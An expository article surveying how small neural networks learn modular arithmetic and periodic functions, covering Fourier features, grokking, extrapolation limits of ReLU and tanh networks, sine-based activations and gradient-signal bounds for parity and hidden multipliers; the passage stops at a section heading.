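# Periodic and modular features in small neural networks: why they are hard to learn, what networks learn, and how interpretability recovers them

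## Remainders, waves and the networks that learn them

Modular arithmetic is the arithmetic of remainders. Counting runs up to a fixed limit, returns to zero and starts again, as the hours do on a clock. Computers do it exactly and with very little computation. Results are more mixed for artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting many numerical weights to fit examples. Ordinary networks fail to learn some versions of the task, while another version is so manageable that researchers train thousands of small networks on it to study how learning works. When networks succeed, their weights usually come to vary as waves, specifically sines and cosines of the input number. Much of the research concerns why those waves appear and how to find them.

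### Remainders as sums of waves

The modulus, p, is the number at which counting wraps around. The residue of x, written x mod p, is the remainder after dividing x by p. A twelve-hour clock has p = 12, and eight hours after seven o'clock it shows three, because 15 mod 12 = 3. The possible residues are the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. The modulus need not be prime, but most experiments with neural networks use a prime because it simplifies the mathematics.

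A function is periodic if its values repeat at a fixed interval, so that f(x + p) = f(x) for every x. Remainders are periodic, and so are sines and cosines. On whole numbers the connection is exact: a remainder is a sum of waves. For p = 2 the remainder alternates between 0 and 1, and a single cosine reproduces it:

x mod 2 = 1/2 − (1/2)cos(πx)

At x = 0 the cosine is 1 and the formula gives 0. At x = 1 the cosine is −1 and the formula gives 1. At x = 2 the cosine is back at 1, and the remainder is 0 again. For p = 3 the formula needs a sine as well:

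x mod 3 = 1 − cos(2πx/3) − (1/√3)sin(2πx/3)

At x = 0 this is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. At x = 1 the cosine is −1/2 and the sine is √3/2, which gives 1 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1. At x = 2 the sine changes sign, and the result is 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. Between whole numbers, both formulas trace smooth curves that are not remainders.

Any list of p values, f(0) to f(p − 1), has a rewriting of this kind, and the discrete Fourier transform is the procedure that finds it. For odd p the result has the form

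f(x) = c + Σ A_k cos(w_k x + φ_k), with w_k = 2πk/p and k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

Here c is the average of the list. The frequency k is the number of full turns a wave makes as x runs from 0 to p, the amplitude A_k is its height, and the phase φ_k is its shift along the axis. To measure how much of frequency k the list contains, we multiply each value f(x) by cos(w_k x), add up the products and multiply the total by 2/p, then do the same with sin(w_k x). For the list 0, 1, 2, the cosine total is −3/2 and the sine total is −√3/2. Multiplying these by 2/3 gives −1 and −1/√3, the two coefficients in the formula for x mod 3. These describe one wave with amplitude 2/√3, about 1.15, and a phase of 150 degrees.

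The transform loses no information. When p is odd, it turns a list of p numbers into one average, plus an amplitude and a phase for each of (p − 1)/2 frequencies, which is again p numbers. (An even p adds one more wave, at k = p/2, which alternates in sign. The formula for x mod 2 consists of the average and that wave.) The transform makes patterns easier to spot. A list that looks like a wiggle becomes one large amplitude and many small ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, apply this real-valued form of the transform to the weights of trained networks.

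The frequencies stop at half of p because the higher ones duplicate the lower ones. When x is a whole number, cos(2π(p − k)x/p) = cos(2πx − w_k x) = cos(w_k x), and the matching sine only changes sign. With p = 7, for example, five sevenths of a turn forward ends in the same place as two sevenths of a turn back. In real-valued data, frequency p − k therefore carries the same information as frequency k. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), like other work in the field, counts the two as one, so a modulus of 113 has 56 distinct frequencies.

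For larger p, representing the remainder itself takes waves of every frequency. Its graph is a sawtooth, which climbs steadily and then drops suddenly, and the wave at frequency k has amplitude 1/sin(πk/p). For p = 113, the amplitude is about 36 for the slowest wave and about 1 for the fastest.

### The networks

A two-layer network has an input, a row of hidden neurons and an output. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer computes weighted sums of the neurons' outputs. Without the nonlinear function, the two layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

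In the usual modular addition experiment, the numbers a and b enter as one-hot inputs. Each is a list of p entries, all zero except for a one at the number's position. Multiplying a matrix of weights by such a list picks out one column, so the first layer works as a lookup table with one learned vector for each residue. A vector that a network learns for an input symbol is its embedding, and many networks have a separate layer for it. Each hidden neuron has a list of p input weights, one per residue, and a researcher can take the Fourier transform of that list. If the weights vary as a sine or cosine of the residue, they form a Fourier feature. This feature must have come from training, because one-hot inputs don't encode that 4 lies between 3 and 5, or that 0 follows p − 1.

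The output is a list of p logits, one score for each possible answer. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss for an example is minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Weight decay continually pulls weights towards zero, so a weight stays large only if lowering the loss keeps moving it away from zero. These networks can be tiny, such as the one with 24 hidden neurons that adds modulo 67 in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023).

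The other standard model is the one-layer transformer, a simplified version of the architecture behind language models. It first converts each symbol in a sequence into an embedding. Attention heads then move information between positions, with weights that depend on what the positions contain, and a two-layer network processes the result. In the best-known example, from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the sequence is a, b and an equals sign, and the logits come from the position of the equals sign. That model has p = 113, embeddings of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons.

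### Three problems that look alike

*Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) proved limits on learning these functions by gradient descent. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete modular arithmetic tables perfectly. The two results do not conflict, because the networks had different problems to solve.

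In the problem of learning from size, the input is a single quantity *x*, and the network must output a periodic function of it, such as sin *x* or *x* mod *p*. Ordinary networks do not continue the pattern beyond the range of their training examples, and if the function varies fast, they may not fit it even inside that range. Takhanov and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 1,000 values of *x* between −100 and 100 to output the fractional part of *ax*, a wave that repeats *a* times per unit of *x*. When they drew *a* from a large range, the squared error never fell below 1/12, the error of answering 1/2 every time.

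By contrast, networks routinely learn to fill in an addition table. The inputs a and b are now bare symbols, and the network trains on some of the table's p × p entries and must predict the rest. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113, and accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent in all five runs. Because the symbols come with no order or spacing, the network can arrange them to suit the task, and it usually places them on circles.

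The table also has a simple description in waves. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the correct table, with a score of 1 for the right answer c and 0 for every other, as a sum over frequencies. In real-valued form and for odd p it is

(1/p) × [1 + 2 Σ cos(w_k(a + b − c))], with k from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, so the bracket adds up to p, but the waves cancel at a wrong answer. For example, when p = 5 and the answer is off by one, the bracket is 1 + 0.618 − 1.618 = 0. A network only needs the right logit to be the largest, so it can use a handful of the waves instead of the full sum.

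Routine success depends on sensible training settings. Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 80 per cent of a table after replacing a tenth of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training answers, including the false ones, and got none of the unseen pairs right. With weight decay of 0.0005, it generalised well without fitting the false answers. With weight decay of 0.001, training did not converge.

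The hidden-multiplier problem fixes a secret number a and supplies examples of x together with ax mod p, or with part of it, such as its last binary digit. The network must predict the result for new values of x. Cryptographers care about this problem because some encryption schemes are based on a version with many secret multipliers. With one multiplier, the problem is mathematically trivial when the full value of ax mod p is given, because a single example is enough to find a: if p = 7 and x = 3 gives 1, then a must be 5. Gradient descent, however, has very little information to use, because for large p the gradient is almost the same whatever a is. Takhanov and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer on 5,000 examples to predict whether ax mod p is odd or even, and training succeeded less often as p grew.

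This is easy to confuse with the table problem, since Power and colleagues also had networks complete the table for division modulo 97. In a table, both numbers vary, and each symbol appears in dozens of training equations that together determine how it relates to the others. With a fixed multiplier, each x appears in only one equation, so if x were a bare symbol, the examples would give no information about any value missing from them.

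### Grokking and the choice of a test case

The table problem became popular because networks learn it in an odd way. Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on tables of various operations, mostly modulo 97. In their most striking run, the network trained on half of the division table. It answered nearly all the training examples correctly within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on unseen entries stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. They named this delayed jump grokking, after a verb from a Robert Heinlein novel meaning to understand thoroughly.

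A small example from Zhao shows what can change during the delay. Suppose the training examples modulo 5 are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A network that has stored these three answers and a network that computes remainders both have a training loss of zero, but only the one that computes remainders will give 2 + 4 = 1. Zhao measures the delay as the ratio of the step at which test accuracy passes some threshold to the step at which training accuracy does, and cautions that the ratio changes with the threshold.

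The million-step run is an extreme case. Power and colleagues deliberately left out weight decay to show how long generalisation can be delayed, and they found that the two accuracy curves stay close together with larger training sets. In experiments on combining permutations of five objects, when the training set was close to the smallest that worked, removing one per cent of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most other changes to training. The networks failed to generalise on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training examples, even with 95 per cent of the entries.

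Accuracy curves show when a network generalises, but not what it has learned. Mechanistic interpretability addresses the second question. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The review borrows researcher Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the machine's instructions are available but the source code is not. Researchers hope the work will give greater assurance about how AI systems will behave. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review that Apollo Research compiled from the views of many contributors, holds that the methods still need both conceptual and practical improvement before many of the benefits can be realised.

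Researchers using a method in that state need cases where they can check its results, and modular addition suits the purpose well because they can run the network on every possible input. Training also takes little enough compute to repeat many times, which is why Pearce and colleagues call the task "the fruit fly of grokking". There were early signs of structure to find. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of an addition network as points on a plane and joined each number to the number 8 greater, the lines ran round in a circle. Nanda and colleagues studied the task to find out whether an abrupt jump in ability hides gradual progress inside the network, and their account of the algorithm made modular addition the standard example. A paper by He and colleagues still calls it a "canonical problem".

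Modular addition is a convenient test case, but anyone who knows that it is the task also knows to try a Fourier transform, and nobody has such a hint for most of what a large network does. Wang and colleagues make a related complaint about theory. They point out that even He and colleagues, in their detailed analysis of training, begin by splitting the weights into Fourier waves and so assume that waves are the right thing to look for.

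## Why ordinary networks do not continue a repeating pattern

When a number enters a network as a single quantity, any repetition in the output has to come from the activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside the neurons. The usual ones do not repeat. ReLU is straight on either side of a single bend, and tanh, an S-shaped function, levels off at −1 and 1. A network of such neurons therefore loses the pattern outside the range of its training data. It also has trouble with fast patterns inside that range, but for other reasons.

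### Far from the data

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved where networks of any fixed depth and width end up as the input moves away from the origin. Write the input as zu, where u is a direction and z is the distance travelled along it. As z grows:

- the output of a ReLU network approaches zW_u u + b_u, which is a straight line in z;
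- the output of a tanh network approaches v_u, which is a constant.

The quantities W_u, b_u and v_u depend on the direction but not on the distance. A single input number has only two directions, left and right, so the output of a ReLU network eventually follows one straight line on each side, and the output of a tanh network approaches one constant on each side.

The proofs depend on how the activation function behaves as its input goes to infinity. A ReLU neuron in the first layer computes max(0, wx + b), which changes slope only at x = −b/w. Beyond the last of these points, each neuron's output is either zero or linear in x, so the next layer receives inputs that are linear in x. Each neuron in that layer can then change slope at most once more before its output also stays zero or linear, and the same argument applies to every later layer. In a tanh network, wx + b goes to plus or minus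 infinity, so each first-layer neuron's output approaches 1 or −1 and the inputs to later layers approach constants. The same reasoning covers any continuous activation that behaves like ReLU or tanh for large inputs, which includes most popular variants.

A wave that never dies out is neither a straight line nor a constant, so no setting of the weights can make a ReLU or tanh network continue it forever. Ziyin and colleagues also tested this by training networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on x, tanh x, sin x and x², using data between −5 and 5 with a gap from −1 to 1. They repeated each case 21 times. Outside the data, the ReLU networks diverged and the tanh networks levelled off, so neither continued the sine wave correctly.

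A single GELU neuron (GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, common in transformers) is flat on one side, but a network of them can diverge on both sides because some neurons are flat on the left and others on the right. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on x² between −3 and 3, and 14 out of 15 diverged on both sides. At x = 200, one of them gave about 1,100, where the right answer is 40,000.

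A ReLU network can correctly continue some functions, such as |x|, which is straight on both sides of zero. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but Rocha and colleagues point out that a network trained on three of the teeth will not produce the other 47, because the training data doesn't determine where their bends should go.

Ordinary networks fail to continue a repeating pattern partly because examples from a limited range barely distinguish the possible continuations. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares sin x with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial. The two differ by about one per cent at most between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is close to 800. When the data don't determine the continuation, the activation function does. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network with five hidden layers of 256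 neurons on the sine between −π and π. Its average error, relative to the average size of the sine, was 0.3 per cent in that interval and 155.9 per cent between π and 3π.

### Counting the bends

Inside the training range, a ReLU network can approximate any continuous function if it has enough neurons. The number it needs depends on how often the function turns. With one input and one hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one bend, so N neurons give at most N bends and N + 1 straight pieces.

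Suppose the network must tell odd numbers from even ones between 0 and 99, with an output above 1/2 for odd and below 1/2 for even. The output has to cross 1/2 between every pair of neighbours, or 99 times. A straight piece can cross only once, so the network needs at least 99 pieces, which take 98 bends and at least 98 neurons. Extending the range to 199 takes another 100 neurons.

More data can't raise this limit. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with 12 hidden neurons and increased the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from putting the bends in better places.

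Depth changes the count. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, observed that adding two functions with s and t straight pieces gives at most s + t pieces, but feeding one into the other can give s × t. His building block is a tent:

m(x) = 2x for x from 0 to 1/2, and 2(1 − x) for x from 1/2 to 1.

Three ReLU neurons compute the tent function, as ReLU(2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)). The output stays between 0 and 1, so, as Zhao notes, it is a valid input for another copy of the same module. One tent has two linear pieces between 0 and 1. Applying it twice gives four, because the first tent's output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, which takes the second tent through its full input range twice. After k applications there are 2^k pieces.

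This zigzag computes whether a number is odd or even. If the numbers 0 to 7 are divided by 8 and passed through three tents, odd numbers give 1 and even numbers give 0. For example, 5 becomes 5/8, and the three tents give 3/4, 1/2 and 1. For 6, the input is 3/4 and the results are 1/2, 1 and 0. Seven tents, with 21 neurons in total, handle every number from 0 to 127, whereas a single hidden layer needs at least 98 neurons to handle the numbers from 0 to 99.

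Telgarsky also proved that shallow networks can't match some deep ones without many more neurons. A ReLU network with l layers of n neurons has at most (2n)^l linear pieces. For the numbers below 2^43, a network with two layers therefore gets at least a sixth of them wrong even with 524,288 neurons in each layer, while 43 tents use 129 neurons and make no errors. The 2026 survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* compares the result to theorems showing that shallow logic circuits need exponentially more gates to match some deep ones.

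Telgarsky's theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The construction also depends on steepness. Each tent doubles the slope, so seven reach a slope of 128. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) asked what depth adds when the weights cannot compound like this across layers. For ReLU networks with one input, they found that depth enlarges the set of available functions by at most a fixed factor, regardless of the number of layers, and that these networks still cannot produce fast waves. They attribute the advantage of depth here to repeated rescaling, not to repeated bending alone.

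In practice, networks can fail to fit a repeating pattern even when they can produce far more bends than it needs. In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) trained a network with five layers of 512 neurons on about 7,000 points from a triangle wave that completes 24 cycles as the input runs from 0 to 1. The wave has fewer than 50 bends, but even on the training data the network did no better than always predicting the average. Powell and colleagues link this to a known tendency of training, although they also penalised large weights, which may have made a steep wave harder to fit.

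### Slow variation first

During training, a network fits the slowly varying parts of a target before the fast ones, a tendency called spectral bias. Rahaman and colleagues named it in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018). They trained deep ReLU networks on targets made of waves at several frequencies, and the networks fit the low frequencies first, whatever their amplitudes. When they randomly disturbed the weights of trained networks, the low frequencies also survived better.

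The shape of the functions is part of the explanation. With one input, a single bend's contribution at frequency k is proportional to 1/k², so a large high-frequency wave needs steep slopes or many well-placed bends. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes this in terms of weights: the settings that produce high frequencies occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of all settings.

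The other part concerns the speed of learning. Let f be the list of the network's outputs on the training inputs and y the list of targets. For gradient descent in small steps on the squared error, the outputs change as

df/dt = −K(f − y).

The neural tangent kernel K measures, for each pair of inputs, how much a training step on one changes the output at the other. In very wide networks, K hardly changes during training, so the error splits into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of K. Each pattern shrinks as e^(−μt), where μ is its eigenvalue, so a pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller than another's takes 100 times as long to halve.

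In an ordinary network, a training step that raises the output at one input also raises it at neighbouring inputs. Steps therefore reinforce one another when the error varies slowly, because neighbouring inputs need the same correction, whereas they mostly cancel when the error varies fast and neighbours need opposite corrections. This is why slow patterns have large eigenvalues. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias this way, with the patterns ordered by eigenvalue.

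This account concerns the order in which a network learns, so by itself it predicts only that fast waves take longer to learn. The calculation does not cover inputs outside the training set, and it assumes that K stays fixed, which is only approximately true of real networks. It also relies on inputs having neighbours. One-hot inputs have none, which is why networks with learned embeddings can avoid the problem.

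### Activations that repeat

An obvious remedy is to replace ReLU with a sine. A network with one hidden layer then computes a sum of terms v sin(wx + b). This sum is a Fourier series with adjustable frequencies, so it keeps repeating outside the data.

Such networks are hard to train. Ziyin and colleagues blame the fact that the sine goes up and down: adding 2π to b leaves the function unchanged, so each solution has infinitely many copies. The copies are all equally good, though, and do no harm in themselves. The damaging minima come from the frequency. Suppose the target is sin x, the network is a single neuron sin(wx), and the data run from −L to L. With δ = w − 1, the mean squared error is approximately

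1 − sin(δL)/(δL).

This is 0 at the right frequency. It rises to about 1.2 when δ is 4.5/L, and after that it ripples around 1, with a new dip roughly every 2π/L. Gradient descent that starts on the far side of the first hump rolls into one of these dips and stays there. If the data cover ten full periods, the starting frequency has to be within about 14 per cent of the right one. Twenty periods of data narrow that to 7 per cent, so a longer record makes the search harder. (There is a further obstacle for fast waves, in that the gradient carries little information about which wave is the target.)

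The best-known sine network is SIREN, which Vincent Sitzmann and colleagues introduced in 2020 to store images, sounds and other signals in a network's weights. Its main contribution is a choice of starting weights that makes deep sine networks trainable. The first layer multiplies its input by a large factor, usually 30, so that the neurons pass through several cycles over the input range. The later layers start with weights small enough to keep the typical size of the signals the same from layer to layer. These starting weights help the network fit fine detail inside the input range, but as Powell and colleagues note, nobody has claimed that they allow extrapolation.

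Sine networks can do very well when the task is exact and the inputs are whole numbers. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, studied sums of m numbers modulo p, where the network receives only a count of how often each number occurs. Two sine neurons with biases are enough for every length m. A ReLU network needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons, for much the same reason as in the odd-and-even example. A list of j ones and m − j zeros adds up to j, so the answer cycles repeatedly through all the residues as j increases. Huang and Li trained both kinds of network on lists of 2 to 19 numbers and tested them on lists of up to 811. With enough data, the sine networks remained almost perfect, while the ReLU networks fell to chance.

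Sine neurons are so flexible that a good fit to the training data may be little evidence that a network has learned the underlying rule. Huang and Li cite a classic example, the rule that labels a whole number x by the sign of sin(ax). Although a is the only adjustable number, there are sets of whole numbers of any size for which every possible labelling can be matched by choosing a suitable a. A sine neuron can therefore memorise arbitrary data if the inputs are unbounded. Huang and Li's guarantees apply to bounded inputs, for which the number of examples needed grows roughly with the number of neurons times p.

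Ziyin and colleagues proposed a compromise called Snake:

Snake(x) = x + sin²(ax)/a.

The slope of Snake is 1 + sin(2ax), which is never negative, so the function rises with a ripple. A network with one hidden layer of Snake neurons can approximate any reasonably smooth periodic function over the whole number line, given enough neurons. The proof uses the fact that Snake(x) + Snake(−x) equals (1 − cos(2ax))/a. The straight parts cancel, leaving a constant and a cosine, and enough cosines, suitably shifted, make up a Fourier series.

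In their experiments, one Snake network continued a sine at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong amplitude, and another followed the yearly temperature cycle of a Pacific island. On image classification, Snake roughly matched ReLU. Snake did not remove spectral bias. On a share index, the network first learned a nearly straight line, then the slow movements and then the fast ones. Assuming cycles is also risky. On the same index, Snake had the lowest error of nine methods for February to May 2020, but it also forecast a recession lasting until early 2022, and US shares instead reached record highs in 2021.

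The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but not that training will find them. Once the straight parts cancel, a set of cosines remains, and the error has the same ripples as before. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, tested this by training a single Snake neuron to learn a signal that another Snake neuron had produced with a = 1. They started from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3, and most runs got stuck at a nearby wrong value.

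Their larger benchmark used signals scaled between −1 and 1. The networks trained on five periods on either side of zero and had to predict the next five in each direction. Without noise, the mean squared error was 0.375 for Snake with fixed frequencies, 0.391 for Snake with trainable ones and 0.209 for a plain sine. A GRU, a recurrent network that predicts each value from the seven before it, reached 0.071. Switching among six optimisers made no significant difference. Ziyin and colleagues recommend a value of *a* between 5 and 50 for periodic tasks, a choice that already requires some idea of the period.

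Newer designs also do better on clean waves than on real data. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) reports that a small change to a standard network cut the error on a sine wave from 1.172 to 0.082. On electricity data, the same change cut the error from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest stretch beyond the training data, but only from 12.2 to 12.0 over the longest. On tanh, which does not repeat, the error rose fourfold.

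### Inputs that repeat

The alternative is to keep the network the same and transform its input. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, replaced x with a list of waves, cos(2πωx) and sin(2πωx), for many random frequencies ω. Two inputs that were close together as numbers can now be far apart as lists, so a training step on one no longer forces a similar change in the output for the other. In kernel terms, the similarity of two inputs now depends only on the distance between them, and the spread of the random frequencies determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Fast waves remain hard to learn if the spread is too small, and the network produces spurious wiggles between training points if it is too large.

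Random frequencies help inside the training range, but continuing a pattern requires features with the right period. If the network receives only sin x and cos x, then x and x + 2π give it the same input and therefore produce the same output. Every new number falls on a part of the circle already covered in training. With these two features, the tanh network of Aguilar and colleagues had an error of 0.3 per cent between π and 3π, compared with 155.9 per cent when its input was the raw number.

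A slightly wrong period can greatly increase the error outside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues also tested waves in several variables, using features whose frequency was 10 per cent too low. The error outside the range was 0.258, compared with 0.008 with the right frequency and 0.554 with no features. Inside the range, the wrong frequency gave a slightly lower error than the right one, so the mistake could not be detected from the training fit.

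Here too, networks do not reliably learn the frequency from data. In another of their experiments, a random table gave each position t in a sequence a label that depended only on t mod P, for periods P of up to 512. Three architectures continued the labels with an average error of at most 0.2 per cent when they received the exact wave of period P. With every other position encoding, including waves with trainable frequencies, average errors ranged from about 5.5 to 99 per cent.

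Writing the number in digits is another option, and for some remainders it gives the answer away. The last binary digit of x is x mod 2, and the last decimal digit is x mod 10. It helps less with x mod 3, which depends on all the digits in either system. Powell and colleagues tried binary digits on continuous signals. They scaled the input to lie between 0 and 1, trained on values below 0.7 and tested on the rest. They compared the digits with Fourier features at frequencies 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and with the raw number. These are the errors beyond the training range for a sine, with 16 digits or 16 frequencies, where 1 is as bad as always predicting the average:

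| Cycles between 0 and 1 | Binary digits | Fourier features | Raw number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| 22.6 | 0.018 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| 17 | 0.293 | 0.353 | 0.990 |

The first row has a simple explanation. Shifting the input by 1/2 changes only the first binary digit and the slowest Fourier wave. A network that ignores these two features repeats what it learned half a range earlier, which is correct when the range contains an even number of cycles. This can't explain the second row, where a shifted copy would score 1.66, and Powell and colleagues say they do not know what produces that result. The method also requires training data that extends past 0.5, since otherwise the first digit is never 1, and it can't make predictions beyond 1 because the digits can't represent larger inputs.

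The most direct encoding is to give the network the remainder, x mod p. An ordinary network then only has to learn one period, but p has to be chosen first. Belcak and Wattenhofer found it by search. They trained many small ReLU networks, each with its own guess at the period, kept the ones that did best on held-out data and tried new guesses near them. The mean squared error on the noise-free signals was between 0.046 and 0.050, the lowest in their comparison, and training took 12 to 15 per cent longer than for Snake with fixed frequencies. A search like this can escape local minima that trap gradient descent, although theirs started with a range that contained the true period.

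A network can also learn from pretraining to assume that a pattern repeats. TimesFM, a forecasting model trained on many time series, continued the sine used by Aguilar and colleagues with an error of 8.9 per cent and no further training. It also predicted something close to a sine when the data came from the Taylor polynomial, and in that case the prediction was wrong.

Aguilar and colleagues recommend choosing between such assumptions by holding out a strip just beyond the training range instead of random points within it. In 300 trials on a sine, the candidates were Fourier features, two polynomials and the raw number. Testing on the strip selected the Fourier features every time, while ordinary cross-validation, which tests only inside the range, selected a polynomial in 56 trials.

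## Why gradient descent gets little signal from fast-varying and modular targets

A network can have enough neurons to represent a periodic function, yet its gradient may carry little information about which weights would do so. Gradient descent works only if the gradient depends on the target function. For some large families of targets, the gradient is nearly the same whichever function is the target. The standard example is the family of parity functions.

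### Parity

A parity function takes a string of d bits and returns −1 if the number of ones at a chosen set of positions is odd, and +1 if it is even. Each set of positions gives a different function, so there are 2^d of them. The learner sees random strings and their labels, but not the chosen positions. This is modular addition with p = 2, where the learner has to discover which bits to add.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks on this task with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, which is more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than guessing. The examples contain enough information to identify the parity, since each one is a linear equation modulo 2 about which positions count, and a computer can solve a few dozen such equations almost instantly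 by Gaussian elimination.

Gradient descent fails because different parities are uncorrelated. Suppose we multiply the parities of two different subsets of positions on the same string. Positions in both subsets cancel, so the product is the parity of the positions in exactly one. There is at least one such position, and flipping its bit flips the sign of the product. The strings therefore pair off with opposite signs, so the product averages zero over all strings and the two parities agree on exactly half of them.

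To see what this does to the gradient, let f be the network's output, h the target and w one of the weights. For half the squared error, the gradient with respect to w is

average of f·g − average of h·g, where g = ∂f/∂w.

The first term is the same for every target, so all the information about h is in the second, which measures how well h correlates with g. One function cannot correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated ones. By Bessel's inequality, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most the average of g². Dividing by the number of parities and adding up over the weights gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved:

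Var ≤ G²/|H|.

Here |H| is the number of possible targets, G² is the average squared length of the gradient of f, and Var measures how much the gradient of the loss varies across these targets.

With d = 30 there are about a billion parities, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically about G/33,000. A batch of m random examples estimates the gradient with an error of around G/√m. Detecting the signal would therefore take about a billion examples per step, which is as many as there are input strings. The bound applies to any architecture, so adding layers doesn't help. The problem is that the gradient barely depends on which parity is the target, not that there are bad local minima.

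### Learning from averages

Computer scientists had a general version of this argument long before deep learning. In the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993, a learner receives approximate averages instead of individual examples. It chooses a function of an example and its label, and receives the function's average value to within a fixed tolerance. According to *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012), the model was mainly meant to simplify the design of algorithms that can handle wrong labels.

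Suppose the learner asks how often the first bit is 1 and the answer is odd. The true fraction is 1/2 if the subset contains only the first position, 0 if the subset is empty, and 1/4 for every other subset. A reply of 1/4 therefore rules out only two of the 2^d candidates. Kearns proved that any learner of this kind needs exponentially many queries for some parity. The gradient of the average loss is also an average over examples, so gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients has the same limit.

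### A hidden multiplier

Takhanov and colleagues (*Machine Learning*, 2025) extended the argument to ax mod p with a hidden multiplier a. Most pairs of these functions are nearly uncorrelated, with a typical correlation of about 1/√p. Some pairs have much stronger correlations: for large p, the multipliers a and 2a give remainders with a correlation of about 1/2, and a and p − a give a correlation of −1.

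Bessel's inequality then no longer applies, but the Boas–Bellman inequality does. For m functions of unit size, it limits the average squared correlation with g to the average of g² times

(1 + √S)/m,

where S is the sum of the squared correlations over all pairs of different functions. With about p multipliers there are about p² pairs, each contributing around 1/p, so S is about p. The factor is then roughly √p/p, or 1/√p. Takhanov and colleagues proved that the variance of the gradient over a shrinks at least about this fast, up to logarithmic factors. The result covers both the remainder itself and its individual binary digits. They proved a matching bound of about 1/√A for waves on the real line whose frequency is a random whole number below A.

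This matters more when p is large. For a 40-bit prime, 1/√p is about one millionth. For p = 113 it is 0.09, and the theorem's constants and logarithms could easily cancel that reduction. The true signal may also be weaker than the bound suggests. When Takhanov and colleagues measured the variance at random starting weights for primes from 300 to 3,000, it fell more like 1/p.

Their training test on waves, in which the squared error stuck at 1/12, is less informative. A network gets that error by ignoring its input. For large a, the fractional part of ax is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best constant answer is 1/2, with a mean squared error of

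∫₀¹ (u − 1/2)² du = 2 × (1/2)³/3 = 1/12.

Training lasted 100 epochs, or passes through the data, but each batch contained all 1,000 training points, so the network received only 100 updates. The task was also very hard for other reasons. There are five training points per unit of x, so once a passes 5 there is less than one point per wave. A sawtooth over this range needs about 400a bends, but the network, with hidden layers of 64 and 128 neurons, can make at most about 8,400, so it cannot represent the target when a is above about 21. A failure in these conditions agrees with the theorem but is poor evidence for it. The theorem guarantees failure only for a number of steps that grows like A^(1/6). Ignoring constants and logarithms, A would have to be about a trillion to rule out success within 100 steps.

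The test on whether ax mod p is odd or even ran for much longer, with 2,000 epochs of 35 updates each. Its success rate fell as p grew, which agrees with the theory. But for the smallest primes, some of the success may come from memorisation. When p is below 5,000, a set of 5,000 random examples must include repeats, so the same x can appear in both the training and the test set.

### What the theorems leave open

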